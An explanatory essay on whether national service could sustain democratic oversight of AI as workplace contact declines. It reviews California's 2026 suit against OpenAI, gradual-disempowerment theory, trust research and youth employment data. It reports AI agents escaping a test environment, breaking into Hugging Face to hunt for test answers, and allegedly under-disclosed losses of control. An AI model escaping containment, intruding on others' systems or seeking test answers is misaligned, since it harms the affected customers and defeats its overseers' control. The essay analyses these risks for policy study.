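# Can national service and other shared institutions preserve democratic oversight of AI as shared work declines?

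## What is collective oversight, and why might it depend on shared work?

Collective oversight is a population's ability to use elections, courts, regulators and associations to learn what powerful actors do and to correct them. These actors include ministries, armies, banks and companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI). A long-standing view in political science is that this ability depends partly on ordinary social ties, because people who deal with one another regularly find it easier to trust, organise and make demands. Adults form some of these ties at work, and AI may remove much of that work. Some writers therefore look to national service, a publicly organised period of military or civilian work, compulsory or voluntary, usually done in early adulthood.

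### A regulator, a court and voters: California and OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little human direction) escaped from a test environment at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. They broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026) reports the state's figures of about 700 agents and an intrusion of roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face said the agents had reached five customer datasets and were apparently looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

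The regulator in this case is California's elected attorney general, Rob Bonta. He opened a formal investigation and, at the end of September, served OpenAI with a subpoena for information, which his office announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on 16 November.

So far the state has received only part of the information it asked for. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office says OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, and had publicly disclosed 27 of those cases. The office also alleges that the company answered subpoenas with little beyond public information, blog posts and redacted messages. These are one side's claims in a lawsuit. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated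 Press that the state was singling out one company over a problem every major AI laboratory has found, as Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. The spokesperson also pointed to the technical and independent reports that OpenAI had published since July.

Correction is now up to a judge in San Francisco. As Smalley (2026) explained in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, Bonta relies on the state's law against unfair business practices and on public nuisance law, which covers harm to rights that a whole community shares. The state wants orders that would change how OpenAI operates, repayment of money lost, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The penalties could be a trivial $400,000 if the judge counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two OpenAI entities.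 Counting one violation per misled customer could give a far larger sum, but the orders probably matter most.

California voters re-elected Bonta 13 days before the suit. *Rob Bonta wins another term as California attorney general* (Daily Bruin, 2026) put his share at 63.6% in the early count and described a campaign about resisting the Trump administration. The election gave Californians the power to remove their regulator, but the result is hard to read as a verdict on OpenAI. National results are nearly as hard to interpret. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) cites a poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but adds that more people named other concerns and that AI's effect on the results is unclear.

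Nothing in this sequence obviously required Californians to trust one another. State lawyers investigated under existing laws. Someone who thinks social ties matter would reply that elected politicians give those lawyers their powers and budget, and keep up the pressure on a rich company only while enough citizens notice and care. On that view, social ties work slowly and in the background, so their effect is hard to see in any single case.

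### Social trust, institutional trust and civic capacity

In public debate, "trust" often refers to several different things. Social trust is the belief that most people, including strangers, can be trusted. Institutional trust is confidence in bodies such as parliament, the courts and the police. The United Nations' department for economic and social affairs (UN DESA, 2024) calls the first horizontal and the second vertical. Civic capacity, by contrast, consists of the skills, habits and networks that let citizens organise and make demands of government, such as knowing how to run a meeting, whom to telephone and how to get a question onto a ballot.

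Researchers measure trust in institutions and social trust with separate survey questions. In *Does universal conscription impose a civic penalty?*, Jakobsen and Serritzlew (2026) asked Danish men to rate their trust in parliament, the police and the military from 0 to 10, and measured social trust on a separate three-question scale.

Trust in politics and trust in other people can move in opposite directions. In the United States during the COVID-19 pandemic, people who disapproved of how the authorities were managing the crisis lost trust in politics but gained trust in other people. A single index of trust would have hidden most of this change, which was especially marked among the government's supporters.

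Civic capacity can also be high where institutional trust is low. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the groups contending over AI policy, reports that 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres, spread over ten states, went against the industry in the November 2026 elections. Such local campaigns need people who can frame a proposal and get their neighbours to vote, but they don't require trust in the companies or in the officials who approve the sites, and suspicion of both may well have helped.

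Trust may also be partly a result of working oversight. In surveys across its member countries, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, found that trust in government is more closely associated with people's sense of having a political voice than with their age, sex or economic position. Women, for instance, were seven percentage points less likely than men to trust the national government, and adults under 30 were five points less likely than those over 50. One reading is that people trust a government they can influence, in which case trying to raise trust first would get the order wrong. The surveys cannot establish this, because people who already trust the government may also be more inclined to feel heard by it.

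### The argument as a chain

The case for national service as a protection for oversight has five links:

1. AI displaces work that people used to do together.
2. People then have less cross-cutting contact, meaning repeated dealings with others who differ from them in class, region, ethnicity, religion or politics.
3. As contact declines, trust and civic capacity fall.
4. Collective oversight weakens, including oversight of AI developers.
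5. National service, or some other shared institution, restores what work no longer supplies.

Bennett (2026), in *From Common Purpose to Common Practice*, makes a version of this argument for the United States. Bennett heads Service Year Alliance, which promotes paid service years. She writes that AI is shrinking entry-level employment just as young people report widespread loneliness, and that a year of service can teach them to deal with people they disagree with. The essay has figures on job postings and loneliness but none on whom young people meet at work, so it does not test the second link. Writers on AI risk raise a similar worry about gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation in them.

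Each link could fail even if the others hold. The first fails if AI changes what people do at work but leaves them in shared workplaces. The second fails if AI removes jobs in which people mostly met others of their own class and education, since little cross-cutting contact would be lost. The third fails if losing a job damages trust through lost income and status, and hardly at all through lost contact. Money or new work would then be a better remedy than a year of military or civilian service. The fourth fails if regulators and courts work equally well in distrustful societies, or if distrust makes citizens more watchful.

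The fifth link is somewhat separate from the first four. Service could fail to build trust even if all of them were true. It could also build trust or civic skill in a country where AI had displaced nobody, and would then be worth considering for other reasons. The full argument needs all five links to be true, which is less likely than it sounds. Someone who gave each link an 80% chance of being true, independently of the rest, should give the whole argument about a 33% chance. The evidence for each link therefore has to be considered separately, in order.

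### How to read the causal evidence

Bennett reports that 91% of people who have completed a service year vote regularly, against 64% of the general population. This gap is weak evidence about the effect of service, because people who volunteer for a year of tutoring or disaster relief probably cared more about public life before they applied. They may also differ in age, schooling and family background, and the most committed may be the most likely to answer a survey from an organisation that promotes service. Researchers call this problem selection bias, and it means the gap combines the effect of service with the effects of whatever led people to join.

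A draft lottery, which decides at random whom the state calls up, avoids the problem. Only chance separates the men called up from the men spared, so in a large enough draw the two groups start out alike, even in ways nobody measured. Some of those called up still don't serve because they fall ill, object or refuse, and some of those spared volunteer anyway.

An invented example shows how to handle this. A country draws lots to call up 1,000 of 2,000 young men. Years later, researchers ask all 2,000 whether most people can be trusted. The table groups the men by how they respond to the draw, though in real life nobody could observe these groups directly.

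| How the men respond to the draw | Called up | Spared |
|---|---|---|
| Serve whatever the draw | 200 serve; 160 trust others | 200 serve; 160 trust others |
| Serve only if called up | 500 serve; 300 trust others | 500 do not serve; 250 trust others |
| Never serve | 300 do not serve; 120 trust others | 300 do not serve; 120 trust others |
| All men who trust others | 580 of 1,000 (58%) | 530 of 1,000 (53%) |

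Comparing everyone who served with everyone who did not exaggerates the effect of service on trust. Of the 900 men who served, 620 (69%) trust others, compared with 490 (45%) of the 1,100 who did not serve. Most of this gap of 24 percentage points arises because the eager volunteers were trusting to begin with and the men who avoid service were not.

The sound comparison is between everyone called up in the lottery and everyone not called up, whether or not they served. Trust is 58% in the first group and 53% in the second, so being called up raised trust by 5 percentage points. Statisticians call this the intention-to-treat effect.

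The five-point difference understates the effect of service on the men who served because of the draw, since the draw changed the behaviour of only half the men. Of those called up, 70% served, compared with 20% of those spared, a difference of 50 points. Dividing 5 by 0.5 gives an estimated effect of serving of 10 points, known as the local average treatment effect. The middle row of the table shows the same 10-point difference, between 60% (300 of 500) and 50% (250 of 500). This estimate applies only to men who served because the draw assigned them to, and not to those who would have served, or refused to, whatever the draw. It also assumes that the call-up letter affects men only by getting them to serve, which would be false if, for example, a man spent a year fighting the letter and became bitter towards the state.

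In the Danish lottery, Jakobsen and Serritzlew estimated the effect on political interest at 0.17 standard deviations for being called up and 0.38 for serving. A government considering a call-up, with all its exemptions and refusals, should look mainly at the first estimate. Anyone who wants to know whether serving itself changes people needs the second.

The standard deviation (SD) measures how widely answers vary, and researchers use it to compare surveys with different scales. If answers on a 0-to-10 trust scale have an SD of 2 points, an effect of 0.2 SD moves the average by 0.4 of a point. For a yes-or-no question on which people split about evenly, one SD is close to 50 percentage points, so in the invented lottery, being called up had an effect of about 0.1 SD and serving had an effect of about 0.2 SD. Social scientists conventionally call 0.2 SD small, but small effects can still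 matter when a programme reaches an entire generation.

Lottery studies compare individuals within one society, a limitation that bears directly on the argument about oversight. If returning conscripts made their towns more trusting in general, the men who weren't drafted would benefit too, and the comparison would miss that part of the effect.

Where there was no lottery, researchers often use difference-in-differences, which compares changes over time in two groups. Suppose a country abolishes conscription for men. Trust in parliament is 50% among men who came of age just before the reform and 56% among those who came of age just after it, a rise of 6 points. Something else may have raised everyone's trust in those years, so the researcher looks at women, who were never conscripted, and finds a rise from 52% to 56%. Subtracting their 4 points from the men's 6 leaves 2 points as the estimated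 effect of abolition. This estimate is valid only if men's trust would have changed by the same amount as women's without the reform. A recession that hit male-dominated trades in the same years would violate that assumption.

Bove, Leo and Giani used a related design across several European countries. According to Jakobsen and Serritzlew's summary, the end of conscription raised institutional trust by 0.026 SD among men but not among women. That runs against the hope that service builds confidence in the state, though the increase is only about an eighth of what is conventionally considered a small effect. Detecting it took surveys from many countries. Jakobsen and Serritzlew had 1,101 respondents, enough to detect effects of about 0.15 SD, so a null result in a sample of that size rules out a large effect on trust but not a very small one in either direction.

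## How could people lose control over AI without a sudden takeover?

Many accounts of AI risk involve a machine, or a small group using one, suddenly seizing power. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a gradual loss of control instead. Governments, markets and cultures serve ordinary people partly because they cannot run without them, and Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI will end this dependence through a long series of ordinary decisions. This explains how democratic oversight could decay as work disappears. But the explanation has little to do with whether people meet or trust one another, which is a problem for the argument that national service would help.

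### Why institutions serve people

People influence large institutions partly through deliberate acts, such as voting, suing and choosing what to buy, and partly because the institutions need them. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, and it needs most of the population to obey the law without constant policing. A company needs workers, and customers with wages to spend. Kulveit and colleagues think this need keeps institutions roughly in line with human interests even where formal controls are weak. For instance, a government that lets its workforce go hungry or unschooled soon collects less tax.

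AI then weakens the need for people's work, even if no minister or manager wants this. Each replaces people where a machine is cheaper or better, and those who hold back fall behind those who don't. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes the same pressure inside companies, where managers hand decisions to AI because refusing would put the firm at an immediate disadvantage.

Most people now influence what companies produce by spending their wages. As machines take over the work, wages shrink and production shifts toward what the machines' owners buy.

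The argument also applies to culture. Until now, beliefs that ruined their followers tended to die out with them or give way to beliefs that left people fit to work. If AI systems write, film and recommend most of what people see, harmful ideas can spread without that check. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson disputes much of the argument but accepts this point.

The state has relied on people who could refuse to cooperate. Officials can leak documents or resign, and soldiers can decline to fire on a crowd. Automating ministries and security forces would remove that check around the time the government stopped needing people's taxes.

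Losses in one system can speed up losses in the others. Suppose AI companies grow rich and lobby for looser rules. Looser rules bring faster automation, and largely AI-produced media present the change as sensible, so fewer voters object. Normally a government can restrain a bad market and voters can replace a bad government, but those remedies fail if all these systems weaken together. The links could also work in people's favour, since voters who still hold power can tax AI companies and pay for independent media. According to the paper, competition tips the process against people because it rewards whoever uses the least human labour and judgment.

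Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people's loss of influence could happen, and become effectively irreversible, even if no AI system ever tried to take power. *preconditions of gradual disempowerment* objects that their framework assumes institutions already serve people well enough for institutional mistakes to be corrected. Where that is false, as in many autocracies, people have less influence to lose, and AI may make an existing problem permanent.

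### A state that taxes AI instead of wages

People can influence a government that needs their work. In a hypothetical country, the government collects 100 billion a year, 60 billion of it from taxes on pay. Citizens want a law that would let inspectors into AI companies. The government refuses because it expects inspections to slow the companies down and cost it 1 billion in tax. The unions then threaten a month-long strike. If the government considers only lost tax, it will give way when the strike would cost it more than 1 billion.

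Years later, AI does most of the work. Total revenue is still 100 billion, but taxes on pay bring in only 10 billion and taxes on AI companies bring in 70 billion.

| Share of workers who strike for a month | Tax lost when pay supplies 60 billion a year | Tax lost when pay supplies 10 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.75 billion | 0.13 billion |
| 50% | 2.5 billion | 0.42 billion |
| 100% | 5 billion | 0.83 billion |

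Before automation, a strike by half the workforce is enough to get the law passed. After automation, even a strike by every remaining worker costs less than 1 billion, so the government can wait for it to end. But the companies can threaten to move a tenth of their operations abroad, which would cost the treasury 7 billion a year.

Citizens in the example can still vote under the same election laws, and they could elect a party that promises inspections. But that party would inherit the same budget and have the same reasons to delay or weaken the law.

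Some evidence for this mechanism comes from rentier states, which rely more on income from resources such as oil than on taxing their people's work. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares an AI-funded state to Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are high-income countries whose governments spend heavily on their citizens. These two monarchies are better evidence that people can live comfortably while having very little say in how they are governed. Norway is a counterexample, because it was a settled democracy before it found oil and has remained one. A rich democracy that automates its economy would start out more like Norway than like Oman, but Norway also kept taxing a working population, which a fully automated state could not do.

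The same paper recommends a tax on tokens, the units of text that AI models process, and urges governments to pass it before they lose the incentive to do so. Such a tax could pay for generous benefits, but it would also make the treasury dependent on AI output, which is the condition the paper warns about. A tax that comes with firm legal claims on the money, written while workers can still press for them, is therefore safer than one that leaves spending to the goodwill of later governments.

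### Lost leverage and lost contact

Losing work could weaken oversight by taking away people's leverage, since withholding labour that nobody needs does little harm. It could also take away contact between people, so that they trust each other less and find it harder to organise. In the invented country, contact and trust determine how many workers join the strike, while leverage determines how much the strike costs the government. If people trusted each other so little that only 15% joined, the strike would cost the government only 0.75 billion and would fail even before automation. A programme that rebuilt trust could change that outcome before automation but not after, when even full participation would cost the government too little.

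Kulveit and colleagues argue mainly that people lose leverage over institutions that can manage without them. They expect AI to replace some human company as well as human labour, but even a country of close friends and good neighbours would be exposed to this loss of leverage. If they are right, restoring the contact that work used to supply might not reduce the main risk.

Contact between people can still help while they have some leverage, which they plainly do today. Workers and voters who can organise now may be able to secure ownership shares, legal rights or limits on automation that would last after their labour has lost its value. On this reading, a programme that builds trust is most useful early, and is useful only if people use that trust to win lasting gains like these.

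National service might directly restore some of citizens' leverage over the state if the state depended on their work. Governments that needed mass armies had reason to keep the support of conscripts and their families. A year of work that a ministry invented to keep young people occupied would not give them this leverage, because the ministry could cancel it without losing much.

### Kasirzadeh's slow build-up to a collapse

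Trust plays a larger part in the accumulative hypothesis, which *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts with the usual story of a sudden takeover. In this hypothesis, many smaller harms from AI build up and interact, weakening a society's ability to recover, until an event it could once have withstood causes a collapse it cannot reverse.

She illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and universal basic income has fallen short because companies resisted the necessary taxes. Deepfakes have made public debate almost impossible, and constant surveillance has led people to censor themselves. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power across three continents. Markets crash and riots follow. Because people no longer believe the authorities or one another, efforts to restore order fail, and regional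 conflicts grow into larger wars.

Kulveit and colleagues' account ends with a world that may keep functioning smoothly, and even richly, without serving the people in it, while Kasirzadeh's ends in a breakdown. In her scenario, distrust does direct damage by stopping people from cooperating in an emergency, so an institution that built trust between strangers would clearly be useful. However, that distrust comes largely from fake media and surveillance, and a year of shared service would probably do little about deepfakes. Unemployment adds to the strain, but the scenario doesn't depend on people having lost the colleagues they used to meet.

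Kasirzadeh answers two objections to her account. The first is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, citing how fast COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is mixed evidence, because the shock spread quickly but most economies and supply chains recovered. The second objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. She replies that this complexity is realistic and calls for better monitoring. She accepts that researchers still have to model these feedback effects and validate the models against historical data. For now, the scenario shows how a collapse could happen but gives no basis for estimating how likely it is.

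### Would people put up with it?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both accounts for leaving out most of what societies do when technology threatens them. He argues that both treat technology as the driving force and include only feedback that makes matters worse. People in these scenarios notice their decline but hardly react, whereas historically people have reacted a great deal. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters struck in 2023 partly over the use of AI. AI now threatens many skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than the Luddites were.

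He adds that countries will diverge. The European Union has stronger worker protection and stricter AI law than the United States, and China's ruling party tightly controls its companies, so he thinks a single worldwide slide is unlikely. If enough people believe that AI will soon overtake them, their reaction could also redirect its development before AI reaches any technical threshold. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity".

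Events in 2026 fit this critique fairly well, because the public did not respond passively. California sued OpenAI within months of the Hugging Face break-in, and voters sided against the industry on nearly all the local ballot measures on data centres.

Whether resistance works depends partly on leverage. Jedlička concedes that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived. The screenwriters could stop productions because studios needed their scripts, and a studio with good enough automated writing would have had less reason to settle. Kulveit and colleagues also consider revolt, but assume that AI-equipped security forces could contain it. A cautious country with different laws would still face pressure from rivals that automate faster, so those laws may delay a loss of control without preventing it.

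Jedlička does not rule out disempowerment. He allows that events might follow the gradual scenarios for years before sudden unrest interrupts them, and he leaves open who would win. But his critique makes a smooth, unopposed decline look unlikely. It also gives contact between people a bigger role than Kulveit and colleagues do, because effective opposition depends partly on people's ability to organise. A revolt by isolated, distrustful people might be violent without making anyone more accountable.

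### Voters and owners keep formal control

The law gives people considerable power that does not depend on their jobs. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a kind of company for AI agents, responds to the worry about disempowerment by noting that humans will still vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Davidson argues that if machines earn no wages, all income goes to the people who own them, and if machines do earn money, governments can tax it at more than half and give the proceeds to people. He also finds it hard to see how political leaders or the heads of AI companies would lose power to aligned AI, meaning AI that does what the people directing it want. These leaders are few enough to coordinate, and truthful AI advisers could warn them of what was coming.

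Defenders of the argument reply that people can keep formal power after losing real power. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, compares future owners to kings, who on paper own everything and command everyone but have very little room to act. The history of monarchy shows that titles can outlast power, but it is poor evidence that power slips away unnoticed. Opponents executed Charles I of England and Louis XVI of France, and later monarchs gave up powers knowing what had happened to others.

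A stronger reply is that owning property protects people only while the state enforces their property rights. People who lose their savings can usually manage if they can still earn a wage, but people without wages depend completely on the state to keep enforcing those rights or paying benefits. By then, the state may have little need of them.

The two sides disagree mostly about who ends up in charge. Davidson accepts that power could concentrate among a small group of owners, executives and officials once citizens' labour loses its value, but he doubts that this group would lose power too. In a set of rough notes, he guesses that, with aligned AI, the disempowerment of all humans is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. The distinction matters less for collective oversight than for the fate of humanity, because a population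 that can no longer correct a few dozen people at the top has lost oversight whether or not those people control their AI.

Officials also need information to use their formal powers effectively. California's attorney general has ample legal authority over OpenAI, yet he alleges that the company did not disclose most of its losses of control. But the allegation came out of an investigation in which he used his formal powers, which suggests that those powers can also help officials get information.

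### Can people win lost influence back?

People can hand over decisions without losing control of them. They delegate to pilots, pension funds and civil servants, and keep ways to change the rules or take the authority back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets two conditions for permanent disempowerment: people must have lost meaningful influence, and they must have no realistic means of ever restoring it. The second condition is very demanding, and showing that AI makes many decisions does not come close to meeting it.

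Davidson thinks slowness is a protection. A coup may be over before anyone can respond, whereas a gradual loss of control leaves time to study the problem as it unfolds, with the help of better AI, so he would put off most of the work on it. *Superintelligence Strategy* gives reason to doubt this, because once essential infrastructure and markets run on AI, a country may be unable to remove it without risking their collapse. A slow process can also become hard to reverse before most people agree that anything is wrong, as happened with fossil fuels and the climate.

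*The enrichment paradox* (2026) offers a mathematical version of the irreversibility claim. Its model is adapted from biology, where bacteria living inside insects lost most of their genes as the insects took over the functions. The model predicts that human skill holds up until AI capability reaches about 0.85 on the model's scale, then collapses abruptly. It also predicts that reserving 20% of tasks for people working without AI would preserve most human capability. As evidence that skills fade, the paper cites endoscopists whose detection of precancerous growths was 21% lower after they lost AI assistance they had used for 12 weeks. This supports the idea that unused skills can decline quickly. It is not evidence for the 0.85 threshold, which comes from the equations, or for irreversibility, since doctors whose skills have faded can retrain. The model also leaves out political influence,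 which people can lose even if they keep their skills.

People have recovered lost influence many times, but often by using leverage that AI would remove. Polish shipyard workers won the right to an independent union in 1980 by stopping work. If machines had been building the ships, the government would have had much less reason to negotiate. Claims that disempowerment would be permanent remain speculative, but past recoveries offer only limited reassurance.

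### Attempts to model and measure disempowerment

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report for the RAND research institute, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) note that there is no widely accepted way to measure this erosion. They use social choice theory, the mathematical study of how individual preferences combine into group decisions, to model which coalitions can determine an outcome.

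A hypothetical example shows why it is useful to count coalitions. Five officials decide by majority, so any three can pass a motion, and there are ten possible groups of three. If AI systems replace two officials, only one group of three humans remains, and it must be unanimous to pass a motion without AI support. If AI replaces a third official, the humans still hold 40% of the seats but can no longer pass a motion by themselves. Counting seats would show a steady decline but miss the point at which humans lost control. Real institutions are much harder to describe this way, because an official who always follows an AI recommendation holds a seat without exercising judgment.

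Other models are mostly diagrams of cause and effect. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a path in which AI with general capabilities displaces workers, after which people cannot afford basic needs and lose their autonomy. Such a diagram helps to show where a government could step in. It also shows the importance of income, which is separate from leverage and contact and which benefits could replace. The diagram cannot show how likely each step is.

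The largest body of data concerns individuals. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week of December 2025. AI models did most of the analysis, screening the conversations and rating how far each could lead the user to hold false beliefs, leave moral judgments to the AI, or act against their own values. The researchers call this disempowerment potential, rather than disempowerment, because a transcript seldom shows what a person really values or does next.

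The most common serious problem, a severe potential for false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, which would be about 76,000 a day if people had 100 million conversations daily. Signs of actual harm were rarer, appearing in 0.048% of conversations for false beliefs and 0.018% for actions, though the researchers think both figures are probably too low. Moderate or severe potential for harm appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development. Users rated conversations with such potential more favorably than average, so market pressure may not correct the problem. Such potential also became more common in feedback that users submitted between late 2024 and late 2025, although a change in who sent feedback could explain the rise.

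The ratings are somewhat loose because, although more than 95% of the AI's ratings fell within one level of a human's, the scale has only four levels. A more basic limit is that the study doesn't measure what Kulveit and colleagues predict. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the 2025 paper, describe the disempowerment in that paper as more structural and permanent. A person can think clearly, act on their own values and still have no influence over the government. The nearest link to oversight is a hypothetical example in which someone short of time asks an AI to write a public comment on a planning decision, and it misstates their view. If that became common, officials would learn little about what residents wanted, even from many comments.

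Measures of AI use across society, by contrast, cover whole institutions but are hard to interpret. The website *Tracking AI Influence* gathers indicators of AI's role in the economy, culture and society. As *a few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out, a programmer who has AI write all their code may be more powerful for it, so adoption figures alone cannot show whether people are gaining or losing control. *The AI Power Disparity Index* would measure the power of the companies and other actors that shape AI, which is closer to what oversight requires, but it is still a proposal and has no results.

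Finance ministries publish one rough indicator of leverage, the share of public revenue that comes from wage taxes. Surveys of trust and records of membership in associations give some idea of contact and civic capacity. Researchers could test the argument directly by combining these measures to see whether governments become less willing to act against AI companies as they depend less on wage taxes, and whether high trust makes any difference once that dependence has fallen. For now, wage taxes remain large enough in most democracies that the data would show little variation, and the oil states are the nearest substitute.

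## How much shared work has AI displaced, and what does losing work do to trust?

By late 2026, AI had probably made it harder for young Americans to get started in some office jobs, but it had not caused a general loss of work. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reported that white-collar employment in the United States had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The worry about shared work is therefore mostly about what AI may do later. Studies of earlier layoffs suggest that losing a job lowers trust and participation for years, though lost contact with colleagues may not be the main reason.

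### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence comes from ADP, which runs payroll for more than 26 million workers at American firms. In the latest version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed a fixed set of those firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure, meaning how many of an occupation's tasks AI language models could take over or speed up. Software development and customer service rank high, while home health care ranks low.

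Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. In the other three groups, it grew by about 10%. If the exposed groups had grown at the same rate, they would now have 110 young workers for every 100 they had in 2022. They have 89, which is about 19% fewer. Older workers show no comparable gap.

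Nearly half of the 19% gap comes from growth in less exposed work, and total employment in this age group fell by only 1.9%, so the figure does not mean that a fifth of young workers lost their jobs. The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed unusual numbers of them. The rate at which young workers left exposed jobs fell at least as much as it did elsewhere. The main effect on contact is therefore that some young people never gain the colleagues they would have had, while people already in work mostly keep theirs.

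Several other Stanford figures are in circulation, and they measure different things.

| Figure | Version of the study | Data up to | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | August 2025 | July 2025 | Relative fall for young workers in exposed jobs, adjusted for changes at each firm |
| 16% | November 2025 | September 2025 | The same |
| Nearly 20% | November 2025 | September 2025 | Fall in the number of software developers aged 22 to 25 since late 2022 |
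| 15% | August 2026 | July 2025 | Shortfall against young workers in less exposed jobs, unadjusted |
| 19% | August 2026 | June 2026 | The same |

The economists changed their headline measure between the original 13% and the current 19%, so comparing the two exaggerates how fast the shortfall grew. On the current measure, it grew from 15% to 19% in eleven months. The figure for software developers in the November 2025 version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* happens to be close to the later headline figure, but it covers only one occupation.

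The older, adjusted estimates have also become less reliable. After improving how they match job titles to occupations, the economists repeated the calculation under the original sample rules. The estimated decline in the most exposed fifth of occupations was about 5%, less than half of what they first reported and too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The estimated decline in the next fifth stayed at about 12%.

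### How much of this is AI?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues say their results are descriptive and do not estimate a causal effect. The gap between the most and least exposed fifths survives when they leave out technology firms or account for interest rates and remote work. It shrinks from 18 to 9 percentage points when they compare occupations with similar shares of college graduates. That could mean that something else, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, hurt educated young workers. It could also mean that AI is best at the kind of knowledge colleges teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of the real effect.

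Timing is another difficulty. Exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic, and about 13 of the 30 points they have since lost relative to the least exposed occupations only reversed that boom. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which updates the figures monthly, reports that with the fullest set of controls the declines become statistically significant only in 2024, and that earlier declines probably had other causes. This is plausible, since few employers could have reorganised their hiring around ChatGPT within months of its release.

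ADP's clients are also unusual. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was about 13 points in the ADP data but only about 2, and possibly zero, in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial firms, where both show a gap of more than 20 points, and differ mainly on education, health and public administration. Young people who couldn't get office jobs may have found work in sectors that the payroll data cover poorly.

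Government records show a broadly similar pattern in hiring. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a Census Bureau working paper, compared industries within each state and found that employment of 22- to 24-year-olds in the fifth of industries most exposed to AI fell by 12% over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release. Lower hiring was again the main cause. Tucker estimates that changes in monetary policy could explain up to a quarter of the relative decline, and finds some signs of trends that began around the start of the pandemic.

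A second Census Bureau paper, *Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026), linked graduation records to employment and pay, wherever graduates ended up working. It measured each college major's exposure by the jobs its graduates used to enter and the tasks AI could perform in those jobs. Among graduates of the most exposed tenth of majors, initial employment fell by five percentage points and initial earnings fell by 13%, according to the paper's September version. About half of the lost earnings came from lower pay within the industries that hired them, and the other half from a shift into industries such as restaurants and retail, according to Gioino (2026), in *College grads shut out of AI-exposed majors since 2022*. The gaps narrow with time but do not close in the years the Census Bureau paper covers.

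Hill (2026), in *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market*, thinks the paper makes an AI effect more likely, but notes that earnings in the most exposed majors were already weakening before ChatGPT. Even if the results are taken at face value, most of the people they describe have jobs and colleagues. A computer science graduate who waits tables has lost income and probably status, but works with other people all day, perhaps a wider range of them than on a software team.

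### Economists who find little job loss

In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) tested whether graduate unemployment jumped in the summer of 2026, because this might be the first graduating class to meet widespread AI use at work. They used the Current Population Survey, the source of the official US unemployment rate, to compare June to August with the same months in the previous four years. Unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 did not rise significantly, either over time or relative to older graduates and young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but were not looking for one added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but this broader rate did not rise significantly in 2026 either.

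The Budget Lab at Yale found no clear link between AI use and employment in October, as EconoTimes reported in *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). The Economic Policy Institute concludes in *Class of 2026* that AI exposure does not appear to be driving the weak market for young graduates, and that a smaller share of them work in jobs that need no degree than young graduates did after the 2008 recession. However, in *AI plays a role in weak labor market for college graduates*, an analysis for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, Smith (2026) sees evidence that AI has reduced demand for jobs whose tasks it does more efficiently than people.

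These findings conflict less than they seem to. A graduate who takes a restaurant job counts as employed in Fairlie and Wu's data and as a loss in the Census Bureau's. A fall in hiring in some occupations can also disappear in a national average, particularly in a survey with few young graduates in each occupation. Most likely, AI has reduced junior hiring in some kinds of office work since about 2024, though nobody has established by how much, and has displaced little work overall so far. But most of the data end by mid-2026 and AI systems are improving quickly, so this is weak evidence about 2030.

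### Do people who keep their jobs still talk to colleagues?

AI could reduce contact between people without eliminating any jobs, if they ask AI the questions they used to ask one another. There is less research on this than on employment, and most of it covers software developers and other office workers.

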